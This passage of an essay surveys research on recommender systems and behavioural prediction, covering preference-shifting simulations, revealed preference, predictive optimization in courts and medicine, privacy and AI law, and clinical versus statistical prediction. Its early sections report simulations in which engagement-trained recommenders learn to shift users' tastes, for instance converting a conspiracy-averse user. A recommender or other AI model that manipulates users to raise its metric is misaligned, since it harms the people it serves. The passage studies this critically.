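|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
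| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' preferences towards a single point. Users ended up choosing things they would have disliked under their original preferences, or under those they would otherwise have developed. The myopic recommender caused a weaker version of the same shift without planning for it. The penalty removed most of the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but few companies would agree, since it is about 30 per cent.

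In practice a company would have only the network's estimates. A penalised recommender trained on those estimates still did well with the simulated users, scoring 15.52 against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. But the network overestimated the worst recommender, the unpenalised long-horizon system, at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It also gave that system a positive score on natural preferences when the true score was negative. An auditor relying on the network would have ranked the systems correctly but underestimated the harm.

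Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which the recommender would act on its incentive. Their simulation therefore shows that a recommender trained by an ordinary method can learn to increase engagement by changing people, but not how often this is possible on real platforms. The paper's method also needs a formula linking preferences to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption can't be derived from behaviour. In the simulation, a moderately wrong formula did little damage and made the predicted choices less accurate, which would give engineers some warning. Real tastes, however, change with people's beliefs about the world as well as with what they expect to see in a feed.

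### Which changes are bad, and by whose standard

Carroll and colleagues offered a random feed as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, though it is a strange model of how people would naturally live. They knew that the penalty would sometimes fall on harmless changes. Deciding what makes a change harmful is a harder problem.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would become a believer if the system showed him some. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so a system that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob originally never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer,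 but once converted he always wants to see it. The scores don't determine which Bob is right, and if we replaced the conspiracy theories with opera and kept the same scores, many people would side with the later Bob.

The 2024 paper goes through eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count, and finds a problem with each.

| Preferences that count | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
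| The person's at the end | Rewards any change that the changed person approves of |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in a Bob who starts out as a believer |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person do better than that |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person's at the next step only | Still favours clickbait, which works at once |
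| One privileged set, such as reflective preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set the person might come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The clickbait row complicates Russell's argument. Clickbait raises engagement today but reduces trust in the platform later, so a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it, which was partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. Shortening the horizon prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others. Serving a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one, and an assistant that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

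Ashton and Franklin think these proposals lack a record of people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that slowly brought this person to like mushrooms would shift their preferences, and a penalty for leaving the baseline would discourage that shift even though the person wants it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that people also care how their preferences change. Someone might welcome a new taste acquired through learning but object if subliminal tricks had produced it.

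In practice, this would mean asking users. Before showing a recommendation, a platform could tell them how it is likely to affect their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also show users the tastes it has inferred, so that they could dismiss a week of watching 1970s musicals as a one-off. Warning users that their tastes may shift requires a forecast, which the 2022 method tries to provide.

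Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could influence meta-preferences too. Franklin and colleagues also warn against giving meta-preferences too much weight. They argue that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, and that some people feel most themselves in emotional moments, when they reflect least.

### Accurate recommendations that go stale

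A recommender can also change people in a way that benefits nobody. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, explains a model from "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste", a 2026 article in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. In the model, people's enjoyment of a style rises as they get to know it, peaks, and falls once they have had too much. Engagement therefore depends on both quality and familiarity, so a poor response may mean that the music is bad or that it is unfamiliar.

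Knight describes two mistakes a platform can make. It may understand the curve but judge experiments after a few weeks or months, even though a taste for a new genre takes years to form. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality and overlook how its own recommendations make songs familiar. In the second case, the platform can settle into what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, where its forecasts are accurate as long as its behaviour doesn't change.

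Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener would rate an excellent style 9 out of 10 when fresh, but has heard so much of it that it now rates 4, the same as a mediocre style. The platform treats the two as equally good and alternates between them, and its forecast of 4 is correct every time. Resting the excellent style for a while would restore it to 9, but the correct forecasts give the platform no reason to try this. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that Knight calls this pattern "straddling", and that the mistaken platform's rate of exploration eventually falls to zero.

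In Knight's simulation, a moderate amount of prediction error made listeners better off because they heard less overplayed music and more unfamiliar music, although too much error harmed them. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) notes that platforms could add variety on purpose, so the result doesn't mean they should predict badly. It also reports that, in Spotify's own tests, a podcast recommender designed to look beyond habit raised discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 per cent.

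The model contains no data from real listeners. Its central assumption has some support for single songs, because *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) found that interest peaked at about 12 exposures and then declined. It is harder to test whether whole genres follow the same curve over years. Knight's main example is hip-hop, which an engagement-driven platform might have dropped in 1978 after a weak trial. But human gatekeepers also ignored hip-hop for years, and it survived because block parties and other routes gave it an audience. The example is better evidence for having several independent curators than for having human ones.

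Knight recommends longer evaluation periods, whereas users in the 2022 simulation suffered most under the long-horizon recommender. These findings are compatible because a longer horizon helps when the harm eventually reduces engagement, as boredom does, and hurts when the change keeps people engaged, as with Bob the believer, who is very satisfied.

### Evidence from real feeds

Researchers can simulate users over any length of time, but the results depend on the assumptions built into the simulation. Field studies observe real people, but *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that they are often short and restricted by platforms. Despite these limits, two recent field experiments offer some evidence on whether feeds shift preferences.

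In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted opinions in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime. Switching the algorithm off did not shift opinions back to a comparable degree. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these accounts after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people identified with.

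Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that those experiments could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped people's views before they began. The asymmetry on X makes it more plausible that it had. The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change what people think, but it doesn't confirm Russell's argument, because it doesn't show that X's system gained from the change or that users became easier to predict. Some of the lasting effect may also come from the accounts users follow.

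The other experiment suggests that some apparent shifts in preference are preferences people already had, which the system has only just detected. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted short videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that some viewers had always liked celebrity content, but the algorithm had rarely shown it to them and so could not learn this before the campaign.

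If that is right, the system estimated its users' tastes more accurately while those tastes stayed the same. However, the researchers randomised who saw the videos and did not observe the viewers' earlier tastes. In Knight's model, a similar rise would occur because exposure created the taste. In either case, the algorithm gained evidence that these people would watch more celebrity videos at three in the morning, but no information about whether they would rather be asleep.

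### Users who steer the algorithm

Behaviour can also change while tastes stay the same, because people know that the algorithm records what they do. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical faults, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person had a five-minute warm-up and then a second five-minute session. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

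The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing.

Participants who thought likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, against 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. Those expecting personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to train the algorithm. People told that listening time mattered seemed to vary it more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after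 correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain the extra likes in the group that heard about likes. It doesn't explain well why people expecting recommendations clicked the pause and back buttons more, since nobody had mentioned those buttons.

In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers, the classifications varied between runs, and a quarter of the answers were unclear. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of them, or opened things in a private browser window so that they wouldn't be recorded.

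This weakens the premise that behaviour is reliable evidence of what people want. Users take some of the logged actions to influence the algorithm, and what those actions mean depends on how the users think it will respond. A company that tests a new recommender and sees more likes may conclude that users prefer it, when they are pressing the button more often to steer it away from bad recommendations. The log can therefore mislead even when people act on their considered wishes, rather than against them as in the two-selves model. But the findings also count in favour of behavioural data, since many of these users were trying to help the algorithm learn what they want.

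People's incentives change when a prediction controls access to something. A listener wants accurate recommendations, but a loan applicant wants approval whether or not the prediction is accurate. Cen and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to labour marketplaces, where people could have both motives. A job-seeker might open adverts for management posts to look ambitious, and avoid a warehouse advert she is curious about in case the site starts showing her nothing else. Her click log would then contain no sign of interest in the warehouse job, even if she needed work by the end of the month and would have taken it.

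## Philosophical and legal arguments about deciding without reasons

A job-seeker's click log doesn't show her reasons for clicking, and whether that matters depends on how the job board uses the log. Her reasons are irrelevant if the board is only predicting how many people will visit on Monday so that it can rent enough servers, but they may matter a great deal if it is choosing which vacancies to show her. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gave economists a precise way to distinguish such cases, and it is probably still the best argument for predicting without understanding.

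### Umbrellas and rain dances

One official faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Another sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only the chance of rain. If X is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the value of doing slightly more of X has two parts:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

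The first part is the action's direct value, which depends on the outcome. An umbrella is useful only if it rains, so the decision-maker needs a forecast. The second part is the value of any change the action makes to the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This part is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, while the first part is zero for a rain dance, which is worth nothing apart from the rain it might bring.

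The 2015 paper does not discuss motives, but they can affect one term in its formula, ∂Y/∂X. Suppose a court clerk expects some defendants to miss Tuesday's hearings and schedules a few extra cases to fill the gaps. That is an umbrella problem, because the extra cases don't change who turns up. Deciding whom to text a reminder is a rain-dance problem, because the text can change who turns up. A man who forgets his hearings will respond to the text and a man who is fleeing will not, so ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the text on attendance, differs between them even if both have the same predicted chance of missing the hearing.

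The paper's real example is joint replacement. Each year about 500,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, have a hip or knee replaced, at a cost of roughly $15,000 each. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues trained a model on the insurance claims of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2 per cent of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with about 44 per cent of the 1 per cent whom the model ranked as riskiest. In a simulation, other eligible patients received the operations that would have gone to the riskiest 10 per cent. This avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million, but it also delayed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

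Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that this is not an umbrella problem, because the model forecasts death, not benefit from surgery. Patients recover at different speeds and place different values on a few months without pain, and the model has no information about these differences. It would also wrongly delay surgery for about four patients for every futile operation it prevented. Wang and colleagues admit that their objection weakens if a hospital applies the model only to the riskiest 1 per cent of patients. The 2015 figures imply that it would then wrongly delay surgery for about three patients for every two futile operations it prevented.

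The 2015 paper had already addressed part of this. The riskiest patients did not have noticeably more doctor's visits, physiotherapy or injections for joint pain than the others, which suggests they didn't stand to gain more from surgery. But insurance claims don't show whether a patient would accept poor odds for the chance to walk at a grandchild's wedding.

Wang and colleagues say they have never come across a problem where causal modelling was unnecessary for finding the best intervention. As a general claim this seems too strong, since the clerk's scheduling problem doesn't need causal modelling. But that decision is about a courtroom, and such problems are much harder to find among decisions about individuals, because individuals usually respond to what is done to them.

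The practical case for prediction doesn't depend on finding decisions that, like whether to carry an umbrella, require only a forecast. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, compared the benefits of predictive algorithms with their net cost to the government in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. In all four areas the algorithm paid for itself. They call for more research and careful evaluation before these systems are scaled up, but critics who reject the systems have to explain what justifies giving up those gains.

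### Choice as the only evidence

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to build the theory of demand on what people buy, without appealing to satisfactions that nobody can observe. Seventy years later Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version of this under the name "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, who reject it, divide it into three claims:

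1. Only choices count as evidence for an economic theory.
2. Two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory.
3. A good theory represents people's choices, ideally as the maximising of something.

An engineer who judges a recommender only by how well it predicts clicks accepts the first two, probably without knowing about the debate.

There are good reasons to trust what people choose over what they say. A subscriber who asks for documentaries but watches sitcoms every night may be describing the person she would like to be. A job-seeker may say he would move anywhere, then skip every advert more than ten miles from home. Neither is necessarily lying, but people can state a preference without giving up the evening or the wage that acting on it would require.

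Respect for people is another reason to rely on their choices. Thoma (2020) describes deriving preferences from choices as a kind of humility about other people's interests. If a system overrides someone's choice on the ground that she really wants something else, somebody has to decide what that is. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that economists who "correct" people's choices in this way are imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that this is bad psychology and bad philosophy. The two-selves model of scrolling is open to the same objection, since its reflective self looks a lot like the trapped agent.

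Sunstein (2020) argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives if those choices are well informed and reasonably free of bias, but should be willing to drop the presumption when the choices make people's lives worse. This rule is sensible for regulators but would be hard to apply in a recommender, because one can seldom tell from a click log whether the person was informed or biased.

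Amartya Sen has long argued that choices don't establish what people prefer. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, he describes a choice as a possible compromise in which the person's own welfare may be only one consideration (quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). In his best-known example, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple politely takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the same guest takes the small one. The guest has picked medium over small and small over medium, which looks incoherent until one knows the rule about not taking the biggest. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims or norms.

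Dietrich and List argue, against Gul and Pesendorfer, that rival explanations that fit all of a person's choices so far can lead to different predictions in a new situation. As a defender of behaviourism could point out, a system that logs which apples a dinner guest was offered, as well as which one the guest took, will learn that this guest takes the second largest, and will predict correctly. But one guest might follow this rule out of politeness and another because of a diet, and at home only the polite one would take the largest apple. Asking the guests might reveal the difference sooner. Dietrich and List compare economists to archaeologists, who dig up pots to learn how the people who used them lived.

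This problem matters more when people often end up in situations unlike those in the recorded data. A film service can mostly ignore it. But consequential decisions often come just after somebody has lost a job, fallen ill or been arrested, when past behaviour is the least reliable guide to what they will do next.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, have an argument that I think is even more awkward for recommenders.

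They show that even if people are perfectly rational and the observer has unlimited data, choices can't reveal which situations make people better off. Happiness may depend on the menu as well as on the item chosen. A smoker might be happier living somewhere that cigarettes were unavailable, but feel like a weakling for moving there on purpose. He never moves, so his choices match those of a contented smoker. Offering him a choice between menus doesn't help the observer, because he will always keep the menu with cigarettes on it. Recommenders select the menus people choose from, so the information they most need is which menus make people better off, and choices from those menus can't provide it.

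Kőszegi and Rabin still consider revealed preference, combined with sensible extra assumptions, the best scientific approach to well-being so far. Many of those assumptions are banal, such as that nobody is happier when a painful death is unavoidable. The remaining dispute is about which assumptions to add, a question that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also leaves open.

### Whether prediction already amounts to understanding

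In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that having beliefs and desires simply means being something whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent that has them. On this view, a motive is a pattern in behaviour rather than a hidden object behind it. If a recommender treats the frightened viewer and the sceptical viewer differently whenever the difference matters, it is hard to say what it has failed to understand.

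Dennett's account gives recommenders less support than it first seems to, because it matters how the prediction is made. He imagined a woman taking a phone call at home from her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner. A human who overhears her half of the conversation predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian makes the same prediction by calculating the movement of every particle in the house, which takes an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett thought the Martian would miss something real unless it also noticed that these people want things.

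A recommender falls somewhere between Dennett's eavesdropper, who predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, and his Martian, who predicts it from physics alone. It has to compress millions of histories into a manageable model, and some of the regularities it finds may correspond to desires. A fair test is whether it still predicts well when circumstances change. The eavesdropper knows why the husband is buying wine, and can therefore guess what the husband will do if the shop is shut. However, Dennett's predictor begins by assuming that people are broadly rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

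### Managing people and judging them

Peter Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* gives a reason to care about motives beyond their effect on what will happen. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much by accident as on purpose, but you will resent it only if it showed contempt. Resentment and gratitude respond to the motive, and Strawson thought that being open to them is part of treating someone as a person. He called the alternative the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a thing to be managed, treated or trained. A court that detains a defendant because of a risk score has taken this attitude, since it would detain him whatever his reason for missing his last hearing.

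*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* contrasts predictions about a patient's biology with predictions about their behaviour. One preliminary model predicts harmful drinking after a liver transplant with an AUC of 0.692, meaning that it gives a random patient who will drink harmfully a higher risk score than a random patient who won't about 69 per cent of the time. If the only aim is to make each liver last, it doesn't matter whether a patient's risk comes from biology or from drinking. A follower of Strawson would object that the hospital has treated a decision the patient hasn't made yet as something that will simply happen to him.

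That objection could also apply to speed limits and minimum drinking ages, which manage people without any interest in their motives, yet few people feel insulted by them. Strawson himself accepted that we can take the objective attitude towards anyone for a while, for reasons such as policy. The objection is strongest when a decision expresses blame, or takes something away from a person because of what others expect that person to choose.

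Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) describes a related case, in which a taxi forces a woman off the road at night. Six in ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, and she has no other evidence of which company was responsible. A civil court needs only to find something more likely than not, so 60 per cent should be enough to hold Red Cab liable, yet most people feel that it isn't. Thomson argues that this is because Red Cab's market share has no causal connection with the accident and would have been the same if a green taxi had caused it. By contrast, if a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's colour helps to explain the testimony.

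A future event can't cause present evidence, but the evidence can point to an intention that would cause the event. A one-way ticket, for example, is evidence of an intention to flee. Motives are therefore close to the ideal kind of individual evidence for a forecast. Belonging to a group in which 30 per cent of people miss hearings is more like Red Cab's market share. A defendant's own record of missed hearings falls in between, because it is about him but can be turned into a probability only by using data on other people with similar records.

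The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), that all evidence ultimately relies on generalisations. We believe a witness who saw an event in good light because such witnesses are usually right. Schauer is surely correct that courts will make more mistakes if they ignore good statistics. But a rule based on market share would make Red Cab pay for every unexplained accident, however carefully its drivers drove, and a defendant scored on other people's conduct has a similar grievance.

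In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, when sentencing, but may not treat them as the deciding factor. It also required a written warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

### Seven objections to predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict an individual's future with machine learning and then make decisions about that individual based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 examples and studied eight consequential ones in detail. They found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in all eight. The last column of the table adds a judgment that Wang and colleagues did not make, about whether each flaw comes from missing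 information about motives or would remain if the system had it.

| Objection | Example | Comes from missing motives? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Two students are equally likely to drop out, one because of bad marks and one because of a move to another city | Mostly |
| The system predicts a proxy | Re-arrest stands in for crime | Partly |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Some courts used a tool whose training data had over ten times their own rate of violent reoffending | No |
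| Life outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS with 137 | No |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often | No |
| People can't contest the decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | No |
| People game the system | Borrowers take out store cards to raise their credit scores | Partly |

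Motives and circumstances matter most to the first objection. A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. A child can get the same high score because of poverty or because of abuse, but money would help only if the cause was poverty.

The strongest reply is that the county doesn't need to know the reason if it can find out what works. As with the randomised court reminders, it could offer money to a random half of the high-scoring families, then target it at the kinds of family that do better with it. The motive mattered only as a way to predict the response, which an experiment measures directly. Wang and colleagues accept that such methods exist, but point out that they need extra data and assumptions, and sometimes years of waiting, so the system is no longer as cheap as its sellers promised. An experiment also can't distinguish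 between two families with identical records.

Part of the first objection would still apply even if the algorithm understood motives perfectly, because acting on a prediction can make it come true. For example, setting high bail for a defendant who is predicted to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. In medicine, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast and those patients then do badly, the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that hospitals should judge prediction models by what happens to patients and not mainly by accuracy.

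Only some proxies are flawed because they leave out people's motives. The gap between re-arrest and crime comes from policing, and would exist even if we knew every offender's motives. Health spending, however, does not show why a patient used little care. Wang and colleagues note that the ImpactPro system uses spending as a proxy for medical need, although unequal access to care makes it a poor one.

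The best reply here is to test the proxy against an independent measure. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, describe such a test of the Allegheny tool. The tool predicts removal from the home, but its developers found that children with high scores were also more likely to be hospitalised with an injury, which is evidence that the score tracks harm. This reply doesn't work when the goal is a state of mind, such as being glad to have watched something, because the only independent check is to ask people.

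Gaming is partly a problem of motive, because the gamer and the honest applicant do the same thing for different reasons. One person opens a store card to buy furniture and another to look creditworthy. But asking about motives may make gaming worse, because an attitude is much easier to fake than a record of past payments. In the COMPAS questionnaire, for example, defendants say whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and the favourable answer is easy to guess.

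Four objections would remain even if a system understood everyone perfectly. A defendant can sincerely intend to come to court and have his car break down on the way. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study because predictions of how their lives would go had been surprisingly poor.

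Unequal errors have a mathematical cause. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will miss a hearing, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 60 per cent of the people who will miss their hearing, and 60 per cent of the people it flags will miss it. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would have attended, or 40 per cent. In the second it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would have attended, or 10 per cent. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by two reasonable measures, but a person who would have attended is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

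Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on developers seems fair for jails and child protection, where people can't choose another provider. The evidence is weaker for predictive optimization as a whole, because they picked the eight cases for their importance, and much of the evidence is partial or comes from similar systems.

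Their alternatives also largely ignore motives. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and another is a set of simple categories, like those the United States used to allocate the first Covid-19 vaccines. Categories are helpful because people can understand them, argue about them and plan around them. Nobody had to ask a nurse what she wanted for her to know that she was near the front of the queue, and why.

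### The privacy case against inferring motives

Even if knowing a person's motive would improve a decision, that person may not want the system to infer it. The result a woman hopes for when she buys a pregnancy test is more private than the purchase itself. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed in 2013 that Facebook likes could predict people's sexual orientation and political views fairly well, though most of those people had presumably not meant to disclose them.

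Knowing people's motives also helps anyone who wants to manipulate them. A pantry that could predict its owner's regret about the Doritos could be programmed to stop ordering them, or to offer them when the owner's resolve is weakest. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. That year Matz and colleagues reported that matching adverts to people's personalities produced up to 50 per cent more purchases. Critics replied that Facebook's delivery system may have shown the different adverts to different kinds of people, so the true effect could be smaller.

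Leaving motives out of a system gives people little protection. A system trained only on clicks can send a man gambling offers at three in the morning, when they work best on him, and so exploit a weakness it has not identified. An explicit label such as "lonely" creates a different danger, because a company can sell it or reuse it for decisions about his insurance, but a regulator can also find and forbid it more easily. Asking people directly about their motives avoids most of the intrusion if they can decline without losing anything, which a loan applicant asked to explain a missed payment usually can't.

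### What the law requires

Legal rights in this area mainly concern the reasons for a system's decisions. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such rights on the ground that people need to be able to speak up for themselves. They need to know the rules in advance so they can plan their lives, and afterwards so they can show when someone has applied the rules wrongly. An institution could meet these needs without considering why a person acted.

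Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still demand human intervention, contest the decision and express a point of view. That last right is the only part of the Article that lets a person's motives be considered. A man can explain that he missed a payment because he was in hospital, though the Article doesn't require anyone to give his explanation any particular weight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company can automate a contract decision even if a human could have made it.

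In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice clarified what the right to an explanation requires in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone is not enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must see the information and weigh the company's interests against the customer's. The required explanation covers why the system refused the customer, but not why she had the record she did.

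The EU's AI Act addresses people's inner lives more directly, mostly by restricting attempts to infer them. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore can't use a camera to judge whether a worker is anxious. The ban doesn't stop a job board from inferring that someone is desperate from a burst of applications at midnight, although the GDPR still applies.

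The Act also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but it allows tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. This closely resembles Thomson's distinction. The Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit. It originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

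American states have concentrated on notice and appeal. California's privacy regulator has given businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and health care. Businesses must tell people before using it, usually let them opt out, and explain its logic on request. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing.

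Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and later postponed its start from February to June 2026. As passed, it would require companies to give people the main reasons for an adverse decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws of this kind in court.

An appeal, like the European right to express a point of view, lets people explain the motives missing from the algorithm's prediction, but only after a decision has gone against them and only if they know about it. A job-seeker who never scrolls to the suitable vacancy on page nine has not been refused anything and so has nothing to appeal.

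## How behavioural prediction compares with human judgement

Laws that let people appeal to a human seem to be based on the assumption that the human will judge at least as well as the formula. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1950s, and have found that when the task is to forecast what somebody will do, a formula that takes no account of motives usually does as well as an expert or better.

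### Clinicians against formulas

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and formulas predict outcomes that researchers can check later, such as whether a patient will relapse or a prisoner on parole will reoffend. The expert forms an impression from the information, while the formula combines it by a fixed rule, perhaps just by adding up points, and so always gives the same answer for the same information. In almost all the studies Meehl could find, the formulas were at least as accurate as the experts.

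Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 studies comparing formulas with human judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled the research on health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. The rest were close to ties, which arguably also favour formulas because they cost less to use than a clinician's assessment. Experience didn't help the clinicians much, and the formulas' advantage held across different kinds of judge and task.

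Clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the information included a clinical interview, where they would hear about a patient's reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the view that formulas fail because they lack information about motives. But the comparison is between ways of combining information, and Grove and Meehl list interviewers' ratings and people's descriptions of themselves among the data that either method can use. The sensible reading is that a person should conduct the interview and then use a formula to combine the results.

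Meehl allowed an exception for decisive facts that a formula leaves out. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. A motive can matter in the same way. A judge who learns that a defendant has promised his brother to leave the country knows something that the defendant's record doesn't contain. The exception helps only if experts can tell decisive facts from vivid but irrelevant ones, and the research on bail suggests that they often can't.

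Beating experts is also a low standard for a commercial product. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, the tool used in the Loomis case, predicts reoffending no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### Judges against an algorithm in New York

The best-known modern comparison concerns judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) draws on records of 758,027 defendants who faced this decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them, and 15.2 per cent of those released later missed a hearing. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed hearing. The study's headline results are about "crime", which in the New York data means a missed hearing.

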